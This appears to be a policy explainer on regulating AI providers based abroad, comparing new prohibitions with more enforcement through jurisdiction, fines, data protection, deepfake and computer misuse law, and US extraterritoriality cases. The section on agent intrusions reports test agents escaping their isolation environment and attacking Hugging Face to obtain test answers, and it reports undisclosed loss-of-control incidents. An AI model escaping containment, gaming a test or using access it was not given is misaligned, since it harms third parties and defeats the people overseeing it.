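# New prohibitions or more enforcement: governing AI providers based abroad

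## Offshore AI providers and the two ways to govern them

An offshore AI provider is a firm that supplies an AI model or service to people in a country where it has no presence, or too small a presence for the authorities to compel it easily to comply. Whether a firm is offshore depends on who is regulating it. A San Francisco lab is domestic for US regulators but offshore for British or EU regulators, though having a subsidiary in their jurisdiction makes it easier for them to compel.

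A government worried about harm from an AI provider based abroad can respond in two broad ways. It can pass a new prohibition, making some kind of conduct unlawful, or pay for more enforcement of the laws it already has. It can do both in principle, but an adviser usually has only one budget and one slot of legislative time to work with, and has to recommend how to use them.

The US Congress has limited room to pass AI legislation. McDaniel reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers have become more willing to regulate AI but may move slowly. After the November elections, Londono pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must also survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. State legislatures move faster. They took up more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according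 to figures that Curl and Rozenshtein cite in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Someone still has to enforce each of those laws, and some of the firms they cover will be abroad.

### Three kinds of provider

Some offshore providers are large firms that sell subscriptions and business contracts in the regulator's country, and they may have offices, bank accounts and staff there. The regulator can threaten all of this. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026) is a letter to a House of Lords committee from the head of online safety at Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay their fines and to own British assets from which the fines could be recovered if they don't.

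Small apps have neither the revenue nor the assets. A few people can build a website around a model, take payments online and incorporate wherever company registration has the fewest requirements. A typical product is Undress.cc, a site for making fake nude images. Ofcom (2025) fined its provider £50,000 for lacking age checks.

Some foreign providers publish downloadable model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and runs on. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's help. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) singles out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba as important publishers of these "open-weight" models. A publisher may sell nothing in the country where people use its model, and so may fall outside that country's rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that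 domestic rules generally bind a foreign provider only when it sells into the territory or operates there. The publisher also can't switch off the model for someone who runs it on their own computer.

When a foreign provider publishes a model's weights, a local company that builds a product on the model is still an ordinary domestic defendant. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call such companies deployers and argue that even countries without an AI laboratory of their own can regulate them effectively. The argument holds for a hiring tool or a medical assistant with a local vendor, but not for a private person who downloads the weights to write malware.

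These categories fit lines of business better than whole companies. OpenAI sells access to models on its own servers, and in August 2025 it also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A foreign regulator might get OpenAI to change its hosted service but still have no control over copies of gpt-oss that other people have downloaded.

### Ruling is easier than collecting

Lawyers divide "jurisdiction" into three powers. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, takes the division from the Restatement (Third) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a scholarly summary of the law:

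- Jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's ability to make its law apply to persons and conduct.
- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its ability to put persons or things through the process of its courts or tribunals.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is its ability to compel compliance or punish the lack of it.

A state may be able to make a rule and try the defendant, yet have no way to make the defendant comply. Suppose Ofcom fines a foreign website under the Online Safety Act, and the website ignores the fine. Parliament has made the rule, and a British court can turn the unpaid fine into a judgment debt. But if the company owns nothing in Britain, bailiffs have nothing to seize, and Ofcom has to rely on a court where the company does have assets to recognise the British judgment.

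Griffiths told the committee that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. The system of fines is a long way from working, but this figure makes enforcement look worse than it is. Ofcom began with small, risky services, the vast majority of them overseas, and it is still pursuing the debts. A provider can also stop the offence without paying, either by complying or by geoblocking (refusing service to users who appear to be in the country).

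Writing a rule that covers providers abroad is easy by comparison. The EU's AI Act applies to providers established elsewhere if they intend their system's output to be used in the Union. A recital quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that this is meant to prevent circumvention. Many governments could copy that rule, but Hacker and colleagues think that only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", have the power to enforce their digital rules abroad. A new prohibition therefore relies on the jurisdiction to make rules, which governments already have in plenty.

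### What enforcement capacity consists of

"More enforcement" can involve adding to any part of an authority's enforcement capacity, which here means the staff, money, technical skill, investigative powers and foreign cooperation it uses to find and stop breaches.

Staff and money are the most obvious requirements for enforcement, and a case abroad takes more of both. Ofcom often has to hire private specialists in other countries to find out who runs a site and what they own. The authority also needs technical skill to detect breaches. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an official can check a duty to submit a model for review by looking for the submission, but can check a promise about internal safety practice only through whistleblowers, audits or investigations. Courts need technical skill too, since a regulator with excellent engineers gains little if judges take years over the technical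 evidence.

Foreign cooperation is the part of enforcement that more funding is least likely to secure. A government can pay for a liaison officer and the paperwork of a request, but it can't make another country's police or judges agree to it.

At the end of 2024, Hacker and colleagues reported €46.5 million for the EU's new AI Office and €116 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute. Britain's larger budget paid for technical skill rather than enforcement. The institute tests models and does research but cannot fine anybody, while the AI Office enforces a statute.

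An enforcement power is a legal power that makes existing rules easier to apply, such as a power to demand documents or to have a site blocked. An authority's existing investigative powers count towards its capacity, but a new power normally needs legislation, however large the authority's budget. For example, Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a service's business or block it from Britain, but only while the service is breaching its duties. If the service comes into compliance but refuses to pay its old fine, Ofcom cannot use these measures, and hiring more investigators would not change that. Griffiths suggested that the committee consider removing the restriction.

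The choice between new prohibitions and more enforcement is therefore less clear-cut than it first looks. Enforcing an existing prohibition may also require Parliament to create a new power, so a government that chooses enforcement may still have to wait for legislative time.

### The case for each side

A rough calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a firm abroad cares only about money. Let *p* be the chance that an authority brings a successful case against it, *L* the loss if the resulting order takes full effect, and *q* the share of that loss which the authority can actually inflict across the border. If compliance costs *C*, the firm complies when

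*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

People who favour enforcement think the problem lies in *p* and *q*. On Ofcom's record so far, *q* for fines is about 0.02, so a £1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would have an expected cost of about £20,000 for a typical small foreign site. Doubling the fine would add only another £20,000. This estimate is crude, because it averages over 11 providers and leaves out the cost of losing British customers, but it shows why a strict new law may change very little.

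A model by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, which treats AI regulation as a game played in turns, leads to the same point. A government makes a rule, and firms comply or evade it. If they evade it, the government decides whether to step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and firms may eventually leave the market. Firms are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance or when they fear that the government will escalate. A legislature that responds to evasion with another prohibition returns to the first turn, and firms that saw it tolerate evasion last time have little reason to expect it to enforce the new rule.

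The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, is the usual cautionary example. Hacker and colleagues say it fell short of its promise for a long time because authorities under-enforced it against big technology companies. Those companies had offices and revenue all over Europe, so distance can't explain the failure. The GDPR is therefore better evidence about enforcement capacity than most offshore cases are.

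Research on deterrence also supports this. Curl and Rozenshtein write that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and infer that monitoring and detection may be worth more than higher statutory penalties. The underlying research mostly concerns crime by individuals, and a company with a legal department may weigh a large but unlikely penalty more rationally than an individual would. But even for a company that makes the calculation above, a higher penalty achieves little while *p* or *q* stays near zero.

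The enforcement side adds that existing law is already broad. Laws on fraud, consumer protection and data protection mostly cover conduct regardless of the tools used. The White House took a similar position in the legislative recommendations it published on 20 March 2026. They favour existing sector regulators over a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The recommendations offer only limited support for enforcement because, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, they bind nobody and direct no agency to act. They therefore cannot supply the staff that the approach depends on.

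People who favour a new prohibition can accept nearly all of this and still object that if no law forbids the conduct, *p* is zero however much the authority spends. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) quotes a complaint that, without a federal framework, old doctrines must "absorb questions they were never designed to answer". The clearest gap concerns dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of the most advanced models were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal duties. So in most of the world, a developer that skips a safety test before release violates only its own commitments.

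Timing strengthens the objection, because liability for fraud or negligence usually arises after someone has been harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable where harm is hard to reverse or comes too fast for a later remedy to matter. Open weights are the extreme case, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model. To prevent the harm at its source, the law has to apply before publication, when older statutes seldom impose a duty.

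The drawback of prevention is that legislators must predict the harm, and for a technology with so many uses they may forbid too much or the wrong thing. Ansari compared three recent AI regimes and found that each set its thresholds by the computing power used to *train* a model and attached no obligation to the computing power used to run it. Developers have meanwhile learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, so a law written for AI, like an older law, can develop gaps within a few years.

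I would not call this a deadlock between philosophies of regulation.

 

Much of it turns on facts about a particular harm: whether some law already covers it, and whether the provider has anything within reach.

### Why the evidence comes from finance

Cases against foreign AI providers began in earnest only in 2025, too recently to show how firms respond over time. The best longer record comes from cases involving swaps and crypto exchanges. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on another price, and a swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange streams of payments. The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives under the Commodity Exchange Act, has pursued firms abroad for more than a decade.

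Trading platforms closely resemble AI providers in the ways that matter for jurisdiction. A trading platform, like a chatbot, can serve customers online without a physical presence in their country. Its owners can move the legal entity or decline to say where it is. When the CFTC sued the crypto exchange Binance in March 2023, the agency's chair, Rostin Behnam, said that "no location, or claimed lack of location" would stop the CFTC from protecting American investors, as NBC DFW reported. The suit applied a 1936 statute to a kind of business that did not exist when the law was written, and it ended in the CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief*.

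However, Congress amended the Act heavily over the years, and gave the CFTC most of its authority over swaps only in 2010. The financial record therefore can't show what the 1936 text would have achieved alone.

A larger difficulty is that the comparison with exchanges fits hosted AI services better than open weights. An exchange holds customers' deposits, keeps a ledger of trades and usually needs a bank, so investigators can demand documents from it and from third parties. A hosted AI service is fairly similar, since it has accounts, payments and logs. But once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer observe how people use the model or trace misuse to its source, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A hosted service can also watermark its model's output, whereas users who run the weights themselves can omit or remove the watermarks.

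An order also cannot undo the release of open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it, while open weights spread quickly and irreversibly. Closing an exchange ends its trading, but every downloaded copy of a model keeps working after its publisher closes.

Some points of control remain. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones. The largest open models also take substantial resources to run and modify, so for now the main concern is misuse by well-equipped actors. Where no defendant can be reached, Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in controls on chips and cloud computing, whose suppliers are few and easier to find. None of these has a close counterpart in the CFTC's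 cases, so lessons from finance apply best to large firms and small apps that run their own services, and only weakly to publishers of model weights.

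## Checking whether existing law already forbids the harm

An adviser who is weighing a new prohibition should first find out whether an old one already covers the conduct. Lawyers do this by breaking each law into its elements, the separate facts that an authority has to establish in order to win. The procedure has three steps:

1. Name the harm as an event, with someone who does it and someone who suffers it. "Deepfakes" is the name of a technology. "A man publishes a fake nude picture of a colleague" is a harm.
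2. List the elements of every offence or duty that might cover the event.
3. Mark any element that the event lacks, assuming that the authority can prove all the facts.

The first step deserves time because the way a harm is described determines which body of law applies. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a company that uses AI to charge each customer a different price, which could be described as invading privacy, overcharging people or discriminating against a protected group.

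A law forbids the harm only if every element of that law is present, and one such law is enough. A gap therefore exists only where every candidate law fails on at least one element. The missing element also suggests how much the law has to change. If an offence fits except for its requirement of intent, the legislature can amend that requirement and leave the rest alone.

Five harms come out very differently under US, EU and British law:

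| Harm | Main existing rules | Element that fails | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI product | Section 5 of the US FTC Act | None | Good |
| Unlawful use of personal data | GDPR and UK GDPR | None (though the rules on sensitive data fit badly) | Good |
| Sexual images made without consent | Offences of creating or sharing them | The toolmaker's act and intent | Partial |
| Intrusion by an AI agent | Computer misuse offences | Intent, if nobody told the agent to break in | Partial |
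| Dangerous capability that has hurt nobody | Negligence, nuisance, consumer law | Injury | Almost none outside new AI statutes |

### Deceptive AI products

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, explained what counts as deceptive in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

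Suppose a foreign company sells a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer without ever comparing the chatbot's work with a lawyer's. Every element of deception is present, and it makes no difference that the product is a language model. The FTC brought nearly this case against DoNotPay, a US company that advertised a "robot lawyer", and settled it for $193,000.

Section 5 already fully prohibits deceptive AI, but its sanctions are weak. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court closed a route the agency had often used to recover money for consumers. A new ban on deceptive AI would add little unless it also gave the agency the power to fine.

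### Personal data, and the ten developers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version apply when an organisation collects, stores or uses information about identifiable people. The organisation must have a lawful basis, tell those people what it is doing, and let them exercise rights such as access and objection. It can breach these rules without intending to. A developer that trains a model on pages scraped from the web will almost inevitably collect personal data, so it already has these duties without a new law about AI.

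Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent 2024 working out what the duties mean for model developers. Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) lists the five questions it examined: the lawful basis for scraping, limits on the purposes of processing, accuracy, how to build people's rights into a model, and which company in the supply chain is legally responsible. Privacy Laws & Business' *The ICO's consultation on generative AI* reports that the ICO confirmed developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" to justify scraping, but only if they meet several conditions. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024) wrote for the ICO that it had found "a serious lack of transparency" in practice, especially about training data.

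In 2025 the ICO began to supervise AI developers directly. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed their practices or committed to doing so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

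The ICO's requests closely followed the existing statute. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that developers had to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, be meaningfully transparent about it, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

Some of the changes the ICO obtained have been made, and others are still promises. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users, which now explains the separate purposes for which the company processes their data while developing a model. It also reports that Apple has said it will update its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment to cover its purposes in processing training data and the filters it uses to exclude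 some of that data. The ICO is monitoring progress on the commitments, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026).

Ten large developers, most of them based outside Britain and one of them Chinese, responded to duties that Parliament had not written for AI, which is good evidence that existing law covers the harm. It is weaker evidence that the harm has shrunk, because both examples concern documents, and a clearer privacy policy doesn't remove anyone's data from a training set. Earlier interventions seem to have had a more direct effect on people's data. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) describes work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta that included stopping data processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations.

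The ICO also depends on cooperation for part of its oversight. When Meta launched its Muse AI product in Britain in November 2026, it agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme that the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) calls voluntary. Meta must comply with data protection law regardless, but a less willing company could presumably decline the scheme.

Article 9 of the GDPR fits AI badly. It restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation, unless one of a list of conditions applies. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of these conditions applies neatly or generally to model development. Yet a developer that scrapes the web broadly is likely to pick up some sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, has proposed in draft guidelines that incidental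 collection may fall outside the prohibition, judged case by case. The processing would have to resemble a search engine's, the collection would have to be unintentional and hard to foresee, and the developer would have to take steps against spreading the data.

The law may forbid too much here, because a strict reading of Article 9 could outlaw the ordinary way of building a large model. Regulators have so far looked for ways to avoid that result. The ICO acknowledges that current training practices make compliance technically difficult and has raised the problem with the government. More enforcement staff cannot solve it, because it is still unclear what the rule should be.

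### Sexual images made without consent

Existing laws already forbid much of this harm. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all US states prohibit deepfake intimate images made or shared without consent. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish them and requires platforms to remove them on request. In England and Wales, sharing such an image is an offence even if it only appears to show the victim, and intentionally creating one has also been an offence since early 2026.

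The result of the test depends on the defendant. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and posts it satisfies every element of the offence. The company whose software he used did not publish the picture, can argue that the user created it, and probably had no intention concerning this particular victim. A site that advertises itself as a way to undress women could still be prosecuted, because English law also punishes anyone who assists an offence believing it will happen, and the advertising is evidence of that belief. The belief is much harder to prove against the provider of a general-purpose image model that some customers misuse.

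Existing law covers individual users, who are numerous and hard to police, more fully than the few suppliers who could stop the harm at its source. The EU has responded by banning "nudification" apps, and the ban began to apply in December 2026.

Regulators can also use data protection law against the supplier. A picture of an identifiable person is personal data, and a regulator doesn't need to prove a sexual or malicious purpose under the GDPR. Poireault reports that the ICO's formal investigations of X and xAI concern their processing of personal data in relation to Grok and its potential to generate harmful sexualised images and video. If the ICO finds a breach, data protection law will have covered a large part of this gap since 2018.

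### Whose intent counts when an agent breaks in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to California's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

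Computer misuse has long been a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who causes a computer to perform a function, intending to get access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank's computers, all these elements are present, and the agent is a tool like any other hacking program.

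The Hugging Face attack is different because nobody seems to have ordered it. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. An agent isn't a legal person, so its aim cannot count as the intent that the statutes require. A prosecutor could look for intent among the people who set up the experiment, but running a test carelessly is very different from intending to gain unauthorised access. On these facts, the access was unauthorised but the intent requirement is not met.

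Rules without an intent element avoid this difficulty. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the ICO's view that an AI system's agency does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility for data processing". The ICO has since asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent agent tests and deployments. But data protection law only covers the part of an intrusion that involves personal data, so an agent that stole trade secrets or shut down a factory could fall outside it.

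Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* examines whether legal frameworks designed for human decision-makers can apply coherently to machines that act with significant independence. The answer depends on whether the law requires a particular state of mind. Duties that bind an organisation regardless of its state of mind extend easily to its use of AI agents, but offences that depend on what a person intended or knew leave a gap when the agent itself chose the act. A legislature could close this gap narrowly, for instance by making it an offence to run an agent with reckless disregard for the risk that it will break into other people's systems.

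### California's suit against OpenAI

California has tried to avoid the problem of proving intent by using civil law. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He brought claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. Both causes of action are much older than the AI industry, and neither requires proof that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anybody.

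The deception claim is easier to fit under existing law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security misled the public. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court accepts that account and finds that the public statements were likely to mislead, it can apply familiar consumer law.

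However, a company can fix deception by saying less or disclosing more. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents and promised nothing, the deception claim would be far weaker, but the agents would be just as dangerous. The nuisance claim is therefore a better test of whether existing law can deal with the conduct itself. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

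The known damage was fairly contained, which makes California's case harder. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. California has to persuade the court that a risk to the public, together with one attack on one company, amounts to interference with a public right. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing the danger. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids.

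The other remedies matter more than the fines. California wants court orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, as well as restitution and the surrender of profits. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 80 incidents counted against two defendants would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading communication as a violation, as a California appeal court did in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a pelvic mesh implant case that ended in penalties of about $302 million.

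OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The first point could matter in court, because it is harder to show that OpenAI behaved unreasonably if every careful developer has the same problem.

Florida sued OpenAI earlier on different facts, but it also relied on older law, in this case the state's consumer protection statute and common law. The suit alleges product liability violations and deceptive trade practices, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In both suits the defendant is an American company with assets that an American court can reach, so an adviser can use them to learn what the law covers but can learn little from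 them about offshore defendants.

### A dangerous capability that has hurt nobody

Suppose a developer trains a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, does no safety testing and makes no public claims about it.

A deception case fails because the developer has made no claim. Data protection law does not cover pathogens. A negligence suit requires someone who has suffered damage, and nobody has. US law makes it a crime to knowingly develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, but the developer has made only software.

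The closest fit is the other half of section 5, which prohibits *unfair* practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt, but it may not cover a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. In a 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the FTC said that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. An appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because its terms were too vague to enforce. The court did not settle whether the FTC's reading was correct, so that reading would be a weak basis for regulating the most dangerous models.

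The duties that do apply come from new statutes. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A California statute in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Even these laws mostly regulate how developers manage dangerous capabilities and do not forbid creating them.

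### Will ordinary law keep up?

Some scholars think that this last gap will spread to other harms. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield argues that "normal legal methods" will not be enough to regulate transformative AI. She begins with how little governments can see of it. Earlier AI systems were built into products, such as credit scoring tools, that were sold or used by businesses regulators already knew. General-purpose models have almost unlimited uses, and even their developers cannot reliably predict their abilities. In one experiment, researchers further trained a model on insecure computer code, and it then suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. Private companies also keep much of what is known about the most advanced models behind trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. A court deciding whether a developer behaved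 reasonably may therefore be unable to find out what the developer could have known.

Regulators have applied broad legal standards to new technologies before. Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938, and the FTC has since applied the ban to television, websites and apps. The CFTC used a 1936 statute against BitMEX, a crypto derivatives exchange. Wang, Selbst and colleagues note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that regulators were applying sector rules to AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. A general-purpose model that screens job applicants raises the same concerns about discrimination as an older hiring tool.

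They also recommend regulating a model's uses and impacts rather than the model itself, warning that rules written for the model are broad but have little substance. The same model may write children's stories and draft legal documents, and these uses have little in common except technical properties such as size and computing power, which are often poor proxies for harm.

That advice works well for the first three harms in the table and badly for the last. It is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the harm arose during internal testing, when there was no customer and no use in the ordinary sense. Hadfield's argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. The FTC can read an advertisement even if the laboratory is secretive, but secrecy may prevent any authority from learning that a dangerous capability exists.

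Neither side is asking for a long list of new prohibitions. Wang and colleagues accept that general-purpose AI requires new regulatory tools to enforce both existing and new laws. Hadfield wants a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested a model and what they know of its risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, and the government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. The scheme could be effective against foreign developers because it binds their local customers. It is in effect mostly an enforcement power, but it would need a new statute.

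Bonta doesn't treat existing law as sufficient. A year before he sued OpenAI, he joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general who told Congress that states need to be able both to use existing laws and to formulate new approaches to AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

### Two common errors

People often mistake an unenforced rule for a gap in the law. Since 2018 the GDPR has required developers to disclose how they use personal data, yet a legislator who read the ICO's finding on transparency in 2024 might have proposed a new law requiring the same thing. The change came in 2025, when the ICO chose 11 companies and started asking them about it. One way to check for a gap is to imagine a regulator with unlimited staff and perfect evidence. If it could win the case under existing law, the problem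 is a lack of enforcement capacity.

Legislation can still help at the margin by raising a penalty or clarifying what the law covers. Clarifying the law is a much smaller job than writing a new code for AI. Curl and Rozenshtein describe California's Assembly Bill 1008, for example, as clarifying that existing privacy protections cover personal information in an AI system's output.

The opposite error is to call a rule sufficient because a regulator has used it to punish a harmful company, even though the penalty was for something other than the main harm. Ofcom, for instance, fined the provider of Undress.cc for missing age checks, not for the fake nude images. An adviser can check for this error by asking whether the victim would be better off if the company complied perfectly with the rule. With perfect age checks, Undress.cc could still have sold fake nudes to adults. Such cases are sometimes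 worth bringing, since a fine or an investigation can disrupt a harmful business, but the adviser should still record that the rule does not cover the main harm.

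## Testing whether the law reaches a provider abroad

After finding a law that forbids the harm, an adviser needs to check whether it applies to a provider in another country. A nexus test determines whether a case is connected closely enough to a country for its law to apply. Some tests are based on the number of users in the country, while others require a sale, a server or an injury there. A provider can avoid meeting a test by removing the connection it requires.

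In the US, an authority has to pass two tests. The statute must cover what the provider did (jurisdiction to prescribe), and the court must have power over the provider itself (jurisdiction to adjudicate). European and British digital laws usually contain a clause defining which foreign firms they cover, and a regulator can apply it without going to court first.

### The American presumption against reaching abroad

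The leading US case is *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought the bank's shares on an Australian exchange and then sued it in New York, alleging that its Florida subsidiary had inflated the value of its business. The Supreme Court rejected the case, holding that if a statute gives "no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none", and that the securities fraud provision gave no such indication.

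Since *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), courts have applied this presumption in two steps:

1. Does the statute clearly state that it applies abroad? If so, it applies as far as the statement goes.
2. If not, did the conduct on which the statute focuses take place in the US? If so, the case is domestic and can go ahead, even if other parts of the story happened abroad.

In *Morrison*, the Court decided that the fraud provision focuses on purchases and sales of securities. The provision therefore applies to trades in securities listed on American exchanges and to "domestic transactions in other securities", wherever the lie was told.

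The presumption is a rule for reading statutes and does not limit what Congress can do. Within a month of *Morrison*, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which let the government bring securities fraud cases over significant conduct in the US or foreseeable, substantial effects there, but did not do the same for private investors. If an American law fails at this stage, Congress can often fix it by adding a sentence or two.

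### Where does an online transaction happen?

Courts treat a transaction as domestic if the parties became bound to it ("irrevocable liability") or ownership passed in the United States. Law360's *Binance Ruling Spotlights Muddled Post-Morrison Landscape* (2024) reports that every federal appeals court to consider the issue has adopted this test. The test works well when two people sign a contract in New York, but it is harder to apply to an exchange that claims to have no location.

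The Second Circuit's *Williams v. Binance* (2024) dealt with exactly that. Customers in five US states and Puerto Rico had bought crypto tokens on Binance and sued it for selling unregistered securities. Binance replied that its exchange was not in the United States, while also denying that it had a headquarters anywhere else. The court found two steps at which the customers could have become bound on American soil:

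- Binance's computers matched each buy order with a sell order, after which nobody could cancel. The customers alleged that most of the servers were in the US, many of them rented from Amazon in California.
- Under Binance's terms of use, a customer who had placed an order had no right to withdraw it. The customers had placed their orders and sent their payments from home.

The Second Circuit wrote that the answer to where matching occurs "cannot be 'nowhere'". But it was ruling at an early stage, when a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and it tied the ruling closely to Binance's refusal to accept any country as its base. Binance had registered in no country, and the authorities in Malta, its nominal home, disclaimed responsibility for it. The court warned that it might decide differently if a trade on a foreign-registered exchange merely happened to pass through an American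 server. A provider can therefore make this test less likely to reach it by submitting to a regulator elsewhere that actually supervises it, and by letting customers cancel an order until a computer abroad accepts it.

Even a domestic transaction may not be enough for the law to apply. In *Prime International v. BP* (2019), traders in futures based on the price of Brent crude oil sued BP and other companies under the Commodity Exchange Act, alleging that the companies had manipulated the price through dealings in physical North Sea oil. The Second Circuit assumed that the traders' own transactions were domestic but still dismissed the case because the alleged misconduct was predominantly foreign. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had rejected this limit for securities cases in *Stoyas v. Toshiba* (2018), so the result can depend on where the plaintiff sues.

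The *BP* rule would help an AI provider more than it would help an exchange. An exchange does its essential work when a trade happens, but a chatbot's faults may come from training and design decisions its provider made abroad years before an American subscribed. Under a statute with no foreign clause, a court could call that conduct predominantly foreign.

### Two clauses that reach abroad

The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to rely on the presumption, because Congress gave it a clause on foreign conduct in the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006. Unfair or deceptive practices involving foreign commerce fall under section 5 of the FTC Act if they meet either of two conditions:

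- they "cause or are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States"; or
- they "involve material conduct occurring within the United States".

A provider with American customers and no American servers meets the first condition if it deceives those customers. A provider that runs a scam on rented American servers but sells only to Germans meets the second, and the FTC can seek restitution for the German victims. To escape both conditions, a company has to give up its American customers and its American operations. Congress renewed the clause in 2020 until 30 September 2027, so anyone planning to rely on it should check that it has been extended.

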